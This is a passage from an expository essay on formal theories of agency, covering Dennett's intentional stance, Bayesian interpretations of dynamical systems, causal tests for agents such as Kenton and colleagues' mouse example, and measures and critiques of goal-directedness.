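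The lower level consists of physical quantities $x$, such as neural activity and the strengths of connections between neurons. These determine functions $X=b(x)$ at a coarser level, much as a network's connections determine what it computes. These functions add no further causes, because if the next value of $x$ depends on $X$, we can replace $X$ with $b(x)$ and get a rule in terms of $x$ alone.

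Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a list of symbols, $c$, that specifies which equation the functions should satisfy. One possible equation is $X_1X_2=X_2X_1$, meaning that the order in which we apply the functions makes no difference. Suppose $X_1$ adds $a$ to a number and $X_2$ multiplies it by $b$. Starting from $d$, one order gives $bd+a$ and the other gives $bd+ab$, so the error is

$$(bd+a)-(bd+ab)=a(1-b).$$

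The lower level then adjusts $a$ and $b$ to bring this error to zero, while $c$ changes according to its own law. When $c$ specifies a new equation, the error jumps and the lower level starts to move again. This is the start of an act, and the law that governs $c$ plays the role of the "I".

Ohmura and colleagues say that the lower level's laws alone can't explain the system's behaviour, although the behaviour doesn't violate physics. This is true if the lower level leaves out $c$. But if the system physically stores $c$, a complete physical description includes it, and a single joint rule covers both levels. The model then describes one part of a system setting targets for another part. This is a real feature of the dynamics, but simple devices have it too. A heating controller could keep a bedroom as warm as the hall by day and only as warm as the garage by night. Its timer starts the heating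 from inside the system by switching the equation, yet few people would call the controller an agent.

The timer is no better or worse off whichever room the bedroom matches. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge this gap, saying it is "not yet fully clear" how a system determines "meaningful" goals internally. They could fill it by requiring the law for $c$ to favour equations that help the system persist, but they would then need to decide what counts as persisting and how long the system must persist.

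## Interpreting a system as having beliefs and goals

Some researchers accept that attributing goals to a system involves choices by an observer, and they study how far the system's dynamics limit those choices. They start from the intentional stance, described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Real Patterns* (1991), in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we instead predict what it will do from physical laws. Dennett estimates that a chess player who takes the intentional stance can usually rule out 90 per cent of an opponent's legal moves without knowing anything about the opponent's brain.

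### Beliefs as real patterns

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object, but physicists have good reason to use it. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. His "mild realism" holds that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, because attributing beliefs to people picks out a pattern that helps us predict what those people do.

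He defines real patterns in terms of compression. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is shorter. If nine dots are wrong, identifying them takes only about 90 bits, or about 10 bits each. A pattern exists in some data if any description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody can find that description. A glider is a real pattern by this standard, because we can describe its path much more briefly than the state of every cell at every tick.

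This criterion doesn't depend on who is looking, but it allows several patterns in the same data. Dennett had earlier accepted that if two intentional interpretations accounted for something's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would show which was right. He thought such a case very unlikely, but it is normal for simple machines.

Simon McGregor gave the intentional stance a mathematical form in 2017 and called it the "Bayesian stance". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) repeats his definition of an as-if agent. A system is an as-if agent relative to a theory of rationality and a set of "cognitive parameters", such as particular beliefs and preferences, if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends. People have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents. This definition lets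 us say in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent without deciding whether a true agent needs something more.

### When a state can stand for a belief

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) applies the idea to a system's internal states. In the paper, a "machine" has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule, possibly random, for the next state. To interpret the machine, we need a model of how some hidden variable produces the inputs. We also need an interpretation map, $\psi$, which assigns to each state $y$ a probability distribution over the hidden variable. This distribution is the belief we attribute to the machine in that state.

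The map is consistent if the machine's beliefs always change as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose the machine is deterministic, the hidden variable $\theta$ never changes, and the model gives input $s$ the probability $\phi(s\mid\theta)$. If input $s$ takes the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$, we need

$$\psi_{y'}(\theta)=\frac{\phi(s\mid\theta)\,\psi_y(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\phi(s\mid\theta')\,\psi_y(\theta')}.$$

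If $\theta$ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. If the belief attributed to the machine gives an input zero probability, the denominator is zero and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine the new belief, so any new belief is allowed.

The definition doesn't mention the machine's real surroundings. A machine's beliefs can therefore be consistent and completely wrong, as a person's can.

Here is a constructed example. A device watches a coin and counts heads, $h$, and tails, $t$. We can interpret its state as a belief about the coin's unknown probability of heads, $\theta$, using the Beta distribution:

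$$\text{Beta}(a,b):\quad \psi(\theta)\propto\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, a head multiplies this by $\theta$, which raises $a$ by one, and a tail raises $b$ by one. The device also adds one to $h$ after a head and one to $t$ after a tail. So the belief always changes correctly whether we read the state as Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) or as Beta($h+2$, $t+2$), which starts with more confidence that the coin is roughly fair.

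The two readings attribute different expectations to the device. A Beta($a$, $b$) belief gives the next head a probability of $a/(a+b)$. After three heads and one tail, this is 4/6 for Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) and 5/8 for Beta($h+2$, $t+2$). Nothing in the device favours either number, and many other readings are consistent too:

| What the device supposedly believes | Probability of heads after three heads and one tail |
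|---|---|
| Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) | 4/6, or about 0.67 |
| Beta($h+2$, $t+2$) | 5/8, or 0.625 |
| The coin's probability of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4 | 0.70 |
| The coin is certainly fair | 0.50 |
| The results come from a shuffled pack of ten "heads" and ten "tails" cards, and from a fair coin afterwards | 7/16, or about 0.44 |

Under the card interpretation, each head makes another head less likely because fewer "heads" cards remain. An eleventh head is impossible under this interpretation, but if one turns up, we can let the belief switch to the fair coin.

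The dynamics do rule out some readings. Virgo and colleagues describe a simpler machine that stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can read it as deciding whether the coin's probability of heads is 3/4 or 1/4, because the odds between these two values depend only on that difference. But we can't read it as having the Beta beliefs above, because one head and one tail return it to its original state, whereas a Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) belief would have changed from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 2).

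Virgo and colleagues conclude that we could in principle test whether a given interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine changes state. The machine's internal dynamics do not determine which consistent interpretation is correct, but they allow that the wider context might help to settle this, for instance if the machine's designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it.

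Virgo and colleagues also show that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other on every input, its belief must be the same in every state. This holds even if each such transition is very unlikely, so a very reliable counter with a little noise would have no beliefs that depended on its count. This is a weakness of demanding exact agreement with Bayes' theorem. They expect that similar definitions will be possible for approximate reasoning, but someone would then have to choose how close the approximation must be.

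### Adding actions and goals

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, an agent receives signals about a state it can't observe directly. Its actions can change this state, and each action brings a reward that depends on the state. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

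Let $m$ be the machine's state, $\omega(m)$ its output and $\psi(m)$ the belief we attribute to it. For any belief, let $\pi^*$ give the best action in the POMDP. The machine's beliefs must update consistently, as before, and its output must satisfy

$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

In every state, the machine must do what would be best given its supposed belief. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden state and the rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically. The machine never observes a reward.

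Their example is based on a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number $m$ from 0 to 1. It gives output 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If $m$ is below 0.1188 and the next input is 1, the new state is

$$\frac{15}{6m+20}-\frac12,$$

and three other formulas cover the remaining cases. This arithmetic doesn't look like reasoning. But suppose a hidden state is either 1 or 2, and read $m$ as the probability that it is 1. At $m=0$, the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It gives output 1, after which the model makes the two hidden states equally likely. Input 1 then has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of hidden state 1 is

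$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35}=\frac14.$$

The formula gives the same answer, since $15/20-1/2=1/4$.

However, the machine's outputs aren't optimal for the rewards in the published example. In hidden state 1, output 1 earns 4 and output 2 earns nothing, yet the machine gives output 2 when it is certain that the hidden state is 1, and later rewards don't compensate for the loss. The example therefore illustrates belief updating better than it illustrates optimal action.

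The coin counter can illustrate both. Suppose it can bet on heads before each toss, and does so whenever $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ is at least 0.65. We can interpret it as having Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) beliefs and as paying 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. After three heads and one tail it bets, which is rational because under this interpretation it expects heads with probability 0.67. The Beta($h+2$, $t+2$) interpretation no longer works at this price, because a device with those beliefs would expect heads with probability 0.625 and should refuse the bet.

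But the price is also part of the interpretation. Suppose the ticket for the toss after $n=h+t$ tosses costs

$$\frac{0.65n+2.3}{n+4},$$

which rises from 0.575 towards 0.65. After four tosses it costs 0.6125, so a device with Beta($h+2$, $t+2$) beliefs should now bet. In fact, this price makes the device's behaviour rational at every toss, because $(h+2)/(n+4)$ reaches the new price exactly when $(h+1)/(n+2)$ reaches 0.65. Strictly, Biehl and Virgo's definition covers only beliefs about finitely many possibilities, but the same trade-off arises if the coin's bias comes from a finite list. Observing actions therefore narrows down the beliefs only if we already know something about the goal.

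### Regulators and doorstops

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat a belief as a list of the environment states that are possible, without probabilities. An observer first chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty "regulating set", $R$, that the joint system never leaves once it is inside. We can then read each agent state $x$ as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany $x$ in $R$:

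$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}.$$

They prove that the system never leaves $R$ exactly when these beliefs update consistently. Anything that regulates successfully can therefore be interpreted as having a model of its environment.

Different regulating sets give different beliefs. For example, suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when on and lets it cool by one degree per step when off. It switches on at 18 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and the observer's good set is any temperature from 10 to 30. If we take $R$ to be the heater's usual cycle, "on" is the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. If we take a larger $R$ that also covers rooms that start out very cold or very hot, "on" is the belief that the room is between 10 and 21 degrees, although the heater and the goal are the same.

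The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" can be complicated, but it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which eliminates suspects as the evidence comes in. They think many interesting systems lie in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

### Every system behaves as if it had some goal

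McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's policy, not its internal states. The policy is how the system's outputs depend, possibly with some randomness, on what has happened so far. They imagine placing the system in an environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. If no other policy would give a higher probability of success occurring at least once, we may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

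Every system has some interpretation of this kind. In an imaginary environment called "doom", success never occurs, so all policies do equally badly and all are optimal.

Such cases can remain even if the system's policy is required to be the only optimal one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy can meet this requirement exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment that gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step but makes success impossible once the system does anything the policy wouldn't do. A system that follows the policy forever succeeds with probability 1, while any departure leaves some risk of failure. For example, a system that departs at the third step has only three chances to succeed, so it fails with probability $(1/4)^3$, or 1/64. A stone that never moves follows a deterministic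 policy, so it is uniquely optimal in an environment where any movement makes success impossible.

A random policy fails the requirement because it is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed.

The environment and goal uniquely determine the system's behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of environment and goal. In classical decision theory, the different utility functions that fit a person's preferences are usually simple transformations of one another. McGregor and colleagues observe that the interpretations in their framework can differ greatly in character.

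Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once, and further successes are worth nothing. At the first step it either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y, but it can't tell which has happened. Action A brings another success in X, and only action B brings success in Y. The system should choose B, so it behaves as if it were certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always interpret an optimal policy as updating its beliefs in this way, by applying Bayes' theorem on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. We can also interpret it as updating without that assumption if we change the imagined environment so that success can happen only once.

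### What the theorems rule out

These results rule out defining an agent as anything that behaves optimally for some goal in some imaginable environment, because everything would then be an agent. McGregor and colleagues therefore question Orseau, McGill and Legg's (2018) proposal for distinguishing agents from other systems by their behaviour.

The results don't rule out every intrinsic definition, because they depend on allowing any environment and any goal, including a testing environment built from a copy of the policy itself. A definition could allow only some environments and goals, and the dynamics might determine which. The theorems also concern outward behaviour, so they don't apply to criteria based on how a system holds together, such as Beer's closure or complete local integration.

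Whether a system has a consistent interpretation of a given kind is also an intrinsic fact. Anyone who knows how the difference machine works, and accepts the definition of consistency, must agree that it can't have the Beta beliefs. The dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent, but not which of those to use. One might therefore attribute to a system only what all its consistent interpretations have in common. For the coin counter, they have nothing of interest in common. A head makes another head more likely under some interpretations, less likely under the card interpretation, and neither under the interpretation that the coin is certainly fair.

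### Choosing between interpretations

A natural way to choose between interpretations is to prefer simple ones. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation, and argues that this supports a stronger realism than Dennett's. Simplicity counts against the testing environments, because describing one requires a full description of the policy, so the interpretation is no shorter than the policy itself. It also counts against the betting device's changing ticket price. But it gives the wrong answer for the plain counter, where the shortest interpretation is that the device always believes the coin is fair. To avoid this, we would have to weigh simplicity against how much of the device's activity the interpretation uses, and the dynamics don't determine the weights. The programs for Beta($h+1$, $t+1$) and Beta($h+2$,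 $t+2$) are also almost the same length, so the choice of programming language could decide between them.

Predictive gain is closer to Dennett's own test, which is whether the intentional stance predicts a system better than the physical stance does. Measures of goal-directedness in causal models develop a related idea. Biehl and Virgo deliberately don't compare the two stances. They assume that we already know the physical dynamics and ask only whether an interpretation is consistent with them. Predictive gain also can't distinguish between the readings of the plain counter, because they all make the same prediction about the device, that one of its counts will go up by one. The figures 4/6 and 5/8 are predictions about the coin that we attribute to the device.

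How much it helps to predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals also depends on the predictor. Someone who could calculate the movement of every particle in a chess player's brain would predict the next move no better by considering that the player wants to win. The gain is therefore a relation between the system and a type of predictor. The stance isn't arbitrary, though, since people with similar knowledge and computing power would benefit about equally from it.

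We could instead prefer the interpretation whose model best matches the system's real environment. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this may be an important idea behind the free energy principle, which derives a system's model from its actual surroundings. But if this were the only test, a system could never be mistaken about how its environment works, and its beliefs could change without anything happening to it. If the coin counter's coin is fair, the most accurate interpretation is that the device knows it is fair. If we secretly replace the coin with one that lands heads three-quarters of the time, the most accurate interpretation is that the device knows that instead.

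McGregor and colleagues admit that they can't yet say which interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer involves bounded rationality, which requires a system to be optimal only among systems with similar limitations. Their example is a driver with no memory who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. If the driver takes each exit with probability $p$, the probability of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. This random policy is uniquely optimal among policies without memory, although a driver who could count would do better. Bounded rationality can therefore explain behaviour that would otherwise look irrational. Bounded rationality would be a good way to choose between interpretations if a system's physical structure fixed its limitations, but in the present framework the theorist chooses which systems to compare it with.

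### Biehl on both sides

Martin Biehl co-wrote the 2016 paper that required agents to be defined from a system's intrinsic properties, as well as three of these papers on interpretation. None of the three describes this as a change of mind.

The earlier two papers treat finding an agent and interpreting its states as separate questions. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor cite the 2016 paper as work on which part of a system is the agent, and present their own work as another approach, concerned with what the system's states mean. Biehl and Virgo connect the two more explicitly. They say that a full account may need to explain how to obtain a candidate system from a closed universe, and cite the 2016 paper as a step in that direction, but they assume a candidate with inputs and outputs. On this view, one would use a criterion such as integration to find the entity, and then an interpretation map to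 attribute beliefs and goals to it.

The 2025 paper on regulators is harder to reconcile with the original requirement. Virgo and colleagues say that an observer must choose the agent and its boundary, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it, and that none of these "seem to be inherent properties of a system". The 2016 paper aimed to derive the agent and its boundary from the dynamics. Virgo and colleagues don't rule this out, and suggest that one might eliminate the observer by studying every possible division, goal and method together, by scoring the alternatives numerically, or by treating the states in which a system still exists as its good set.

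## Causal models and the claim that agency depends on a frame of reference

Almost any behaviour is optimal for some goal in some environment, so a system's behaviour alone can't show that it has a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead consider what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

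Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The constant bit and the fresh coin toss both pass the test for non-heteronomy, but this definition excludes them because neither would change if its effects did.

### A mouse on ice

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it headed for with probability $p=0.75$ and in the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q=0.9$ and in the left-hand one otherwise. Write $D$ for the direction, $X$ for the mouse's final position and $U$ for its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. $D$ influences $X$, and $X$ influences $U$. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

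$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70,$$

while one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30.

Each variable also has a "mechanism", which specifies how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism of $X$ is the value of $p$, the mechanism of $U$ is the value of $q$, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Kenton and colleagues change the other mechanisms and check whether the mouse's rule changes in response:

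1. Lower $p$ to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Heading right now succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse switches to heading left.
2. Restore $p$ and lower $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse again switches to heading left.
3. Let a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets the cheese, wherever it ends up, and vary $p$ again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.
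4. Let a coin toss decide where the mouse ends up, whichever way it heads, and vary $q$ again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it was responding to $q$ because its choice made a difference.

The procedure classifies $D$ as a decision and $U$ as a utility. The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the changes, so Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that it repeats the task many times and learns from earlier attempts.

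They prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. One is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond as the mouse's rule does, which rules out false positives by stipulation. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents of this kind if they are present, but not that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. Another assumption fails when a human and a robot helper share a single utility, and the procedure then counts the two as one agent.

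The procedure also leaves open how much of a system's history to include. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for software trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the trained software usually doesn't.

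### One thermometer, three models

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the model contains. They illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that a manufacturer makes from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
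| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a frame is a choice of variables. The number of agents can also depend on the frame. In a common design for learning software, an "actor" chooses actions using predictions of the rewards from a "critic". A detailed model of this system contains two agents, and a coarser model that omits the critic's predictions contains only one.

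The three thermometer models don't contradict one another. In the first, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the manufacturer follows the blueprint, which wouldn't change if people measured temperature on another scale. In the second, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, which would change. Kenton and colleagues also advise, for example, that investigators should know how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This advice excludes some bad models, but it doesn't settle which of the two descriptions in the XOR example to use, since every combination of values is possible in both.

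### Do causes presuppose agents?

A definition of agents in terms of causes would be circular if the definition of causes already mentioned agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry describes a 1993 theory by Peter Menzies and Huw Price that defines causes this way. In their view, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second.

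The philosopher James Woodward replies that an intervention's causal character matters, and that freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. If an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer's dial to match it, the dial will still predict storms, though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, a doctor may freely give patients a useless drug, and they may recover because they expect to. A proper intervention on one thing can affect another only through the first. A randomising device could carry out such an intervention as well as a person could.

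Woodward's account removes agents from the definition of causes, but it defines interventions in causal terms, so it can't reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. This matters little if we begin with a dynamical system, because the transition rule gives the next state, or its probabilities, for any present state, including states the system would never reach by itself. When Beer placed arrangements of cells around a glider, Life's rule determined what followed, as it would have if the arrangements had arisen by chance.

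Changing a mechanism is harder to make sense of, because the rule of a dynamical system never changes. We can vary the slipperiness of the floor only if the state includes something that determines it, such as the thickness of the ice. A mechanism would then be a part of the state that changes slowly enough for the mouse to learn about it. The suggestion that the mouse repeats its task fits this reading, but somebody still has to decide how slowly that part must change to count as a mechanism.

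In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price still defends the link between causes and agents, but he no longer tries to reduce one to the other. He wants to explain how people came to think in terms of causes. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire the concept of a cause, but they didn't need the concept of an agent. Theorists can use causal language to describe what those ancestors did. A causal definition of agents is therefore compatible with this version of the theory.

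Price still thinks that causation depends partly on our perspective. He imagines agents who sense time in the opposite direction and would therefore disagree with us about which of two events was the cause. In the Game of Life, however, the rule itself gives time a direction. A blank grid and a grid with one ON cell both lead to a blank grid, so the present state doesn't determine the previous one.

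### Scoring the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we draw the same causal model without labelling any variables as mechanisms, Kenton and colleagues' procedure no longer finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses ordinary causal models and gives a number instead of a yes or no. It follows Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

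In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each with probability 1/2, and moves one way or the other. Let its utility $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that wants cheese may still be clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues predict its behaviour with a family of policies that range from random to perfect:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

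Here $s$ is the position of the cheese, $d$ is the mouse's move, and $\beta$ is its competence. At $\beta=0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always moves towards the cheese. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, this family contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. With $n$ possible moves, the mouse's goal-directedness is

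$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb E\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\tfrac1n\right],$$

which measures how much better the best policy in the family predicts the mouse than random guessing does.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives this move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets about −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two moves. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, but they note that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

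Doubling the utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, but changing which variables we treat as possible goals can. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the goal, much as every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in one of McGregor and colleagues' testing environments. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The score also depends on the situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different surroundings.

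They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two, three or four squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When the researchers used a program to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score was between 32 and 36 for every size of goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the full goal for which it was optimal.

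### No cheese, any cheese and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several objections to this measure. First, if there is no cheese in the grid, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random would be as goal-directed as one trying to find some.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility it can't influence. If all policies earn the same average utility, the most random of them is random movement. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese then predicts its behaviour no better than random guessing, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviour is still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But all behaviour is equal here only because it all scores zero.

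Two of their other cases have the same answer. They imagine a stone in place of the mouse, and accept that the proposition may already cover it. A stone has only one possible "move", so random guessing predicts it perfectly. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how we formalise the case. The proposition, as stated, requires no causal path from the decision to the utility, and a modeller might draw one here. But the proof needs only that every policy earn the same average utility, which is true however we draw the diagram.

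One limitation is that a hungry mouse in an empty grid also scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may mean only that the chosen variables provide no evidence of a goal.

The proposition doesn't help us choose between more and less specific goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat now, to eat later, or only to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that for any goal we can describe another that adds one more condition, and that it is hard to tell which of the two a system has.

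Letting the utility depend on more detail can never lower the best score, because any utility that depends on whether the mouse gets cheese is also a utility that depends on which cheese it gets, if any. Similarly, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by affecting whether it reaches the cheese, the mouse will look at least as goal-directed towards reaching the cheese as towards eating it.

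Experiments can settle some of these questions. We could swap the cheddar for mozzarella, or let the mouse reach the cheese but not eat it, much as Kenton and colleagues broke the link between position and utility. How the mouse responds is a fact about the mouse. If it treats cheddar and mozzarella alike in every test, there is probably no further fact about which one it wants. But there are infinitely many possible distinctions, so an investigator always has to choose which ones to test.

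In the last objection, two mice smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision influences the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the measure doesn't allow. One mouse may also be bluffing when it walks away from the cheese. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

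The loop isn't a serious problem in a dynamical system. If the mice move at the same time, each responds only to the other's previous move, so all influences run forward in time. The calculation still takes a lot of computation, but that doesn't make its result subjective.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we could find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to work out from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, but allow that the classifiers may be at fault. The second explanation should be taken more seriously, because a network's weights determine everything it does. Unless the two tasks required the same answers, the classifiers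 missed a difference that was in the weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and that a score indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system it describes. They are right about what the score measures, but the fit doesn't depend on who calculates it. Once we choose the cheese as the possible goal, the score of 0.19 follows from what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues never claimed to detect anything beyond predictive success, so they could accept most of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion.

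### Four properties and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions and treat adaptivity as a separate one. In their view, deciding whether a system has each property requires a prior commitment, and a frame is the set of all four commitments:

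| Property | What the system must have | What we must first choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary between it and its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | Actions that originate within it | Which causal variables to use |
| Normativity | Goals or norms that regulate what it does | How to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones |
| Adaptivity | Outputs that it adjusts in pursuit of its goals | Which changes of behaviour count as adapting |

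They illustrate individuality with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We could count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its entire neural network or only the last few layers, and the program's best policy may depend on which we choose.

A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, unlike a wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* for the claim that such judgments depend on the choice of causal variables.

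Normativity needs a further principle because we can attribute a goal to anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is also consistent with any behaviour, as in McGregor and colleagues' "doom" environment.

Their example for adaptivity is a fixed policy that assigns an action to each input. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, because its output changes with its input, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

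Abel and colleagues describe these commitments as arbitrary. They present their argument as purely philosophical, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame, and they leave open how we should choose a frame.

Rovelli also makes agency relative to a description, and gives the example of a gas that heats up when it is compressed. A person can compress it by pushing a piston, or the wind can by driving air down a mountainside, and someone who studies only the gas can treat either as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' stricter test would exclude the wind, because a person might stop pushing if the gas responded differently, but the wind would keep blowing.

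Rovelli says the point at which a description starts ignoring physical links is arbitrary, but his account limits where choices can occur. Entropy must rise by more than the information that a choice produces. In his model, an agent at the same temperature as its surroundings can't choose. The variables in the large-scale description must also come close to predicting one another without the microscopic details, and most sets of variables don't.

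### From relative to arbitrary

Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but not on anyone's opinion. A passenger seated on a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of zero relative to the train and 30 metres per second relative to the platform, and everyone who measures correctly gets the same two answers. A frame also doesn't need an observer inside it, so if agency depends on a frame, that wouldn't by itself restart Barandiaran and colleagues' regress of observers.

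Physicists can also convert velocities between frames by adding or subtracting the frames' relative speed, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame. The choice of frame is arbitrary but harmless because no information is lost. Abel and colleagues have no general way to convert between their frames. Causal models provide a partial one, since the full model of the thermometer determines what we will find in the two smaller models. The XOR example supports their claim better, because its two descriptions contain the same information but lead to different agents.

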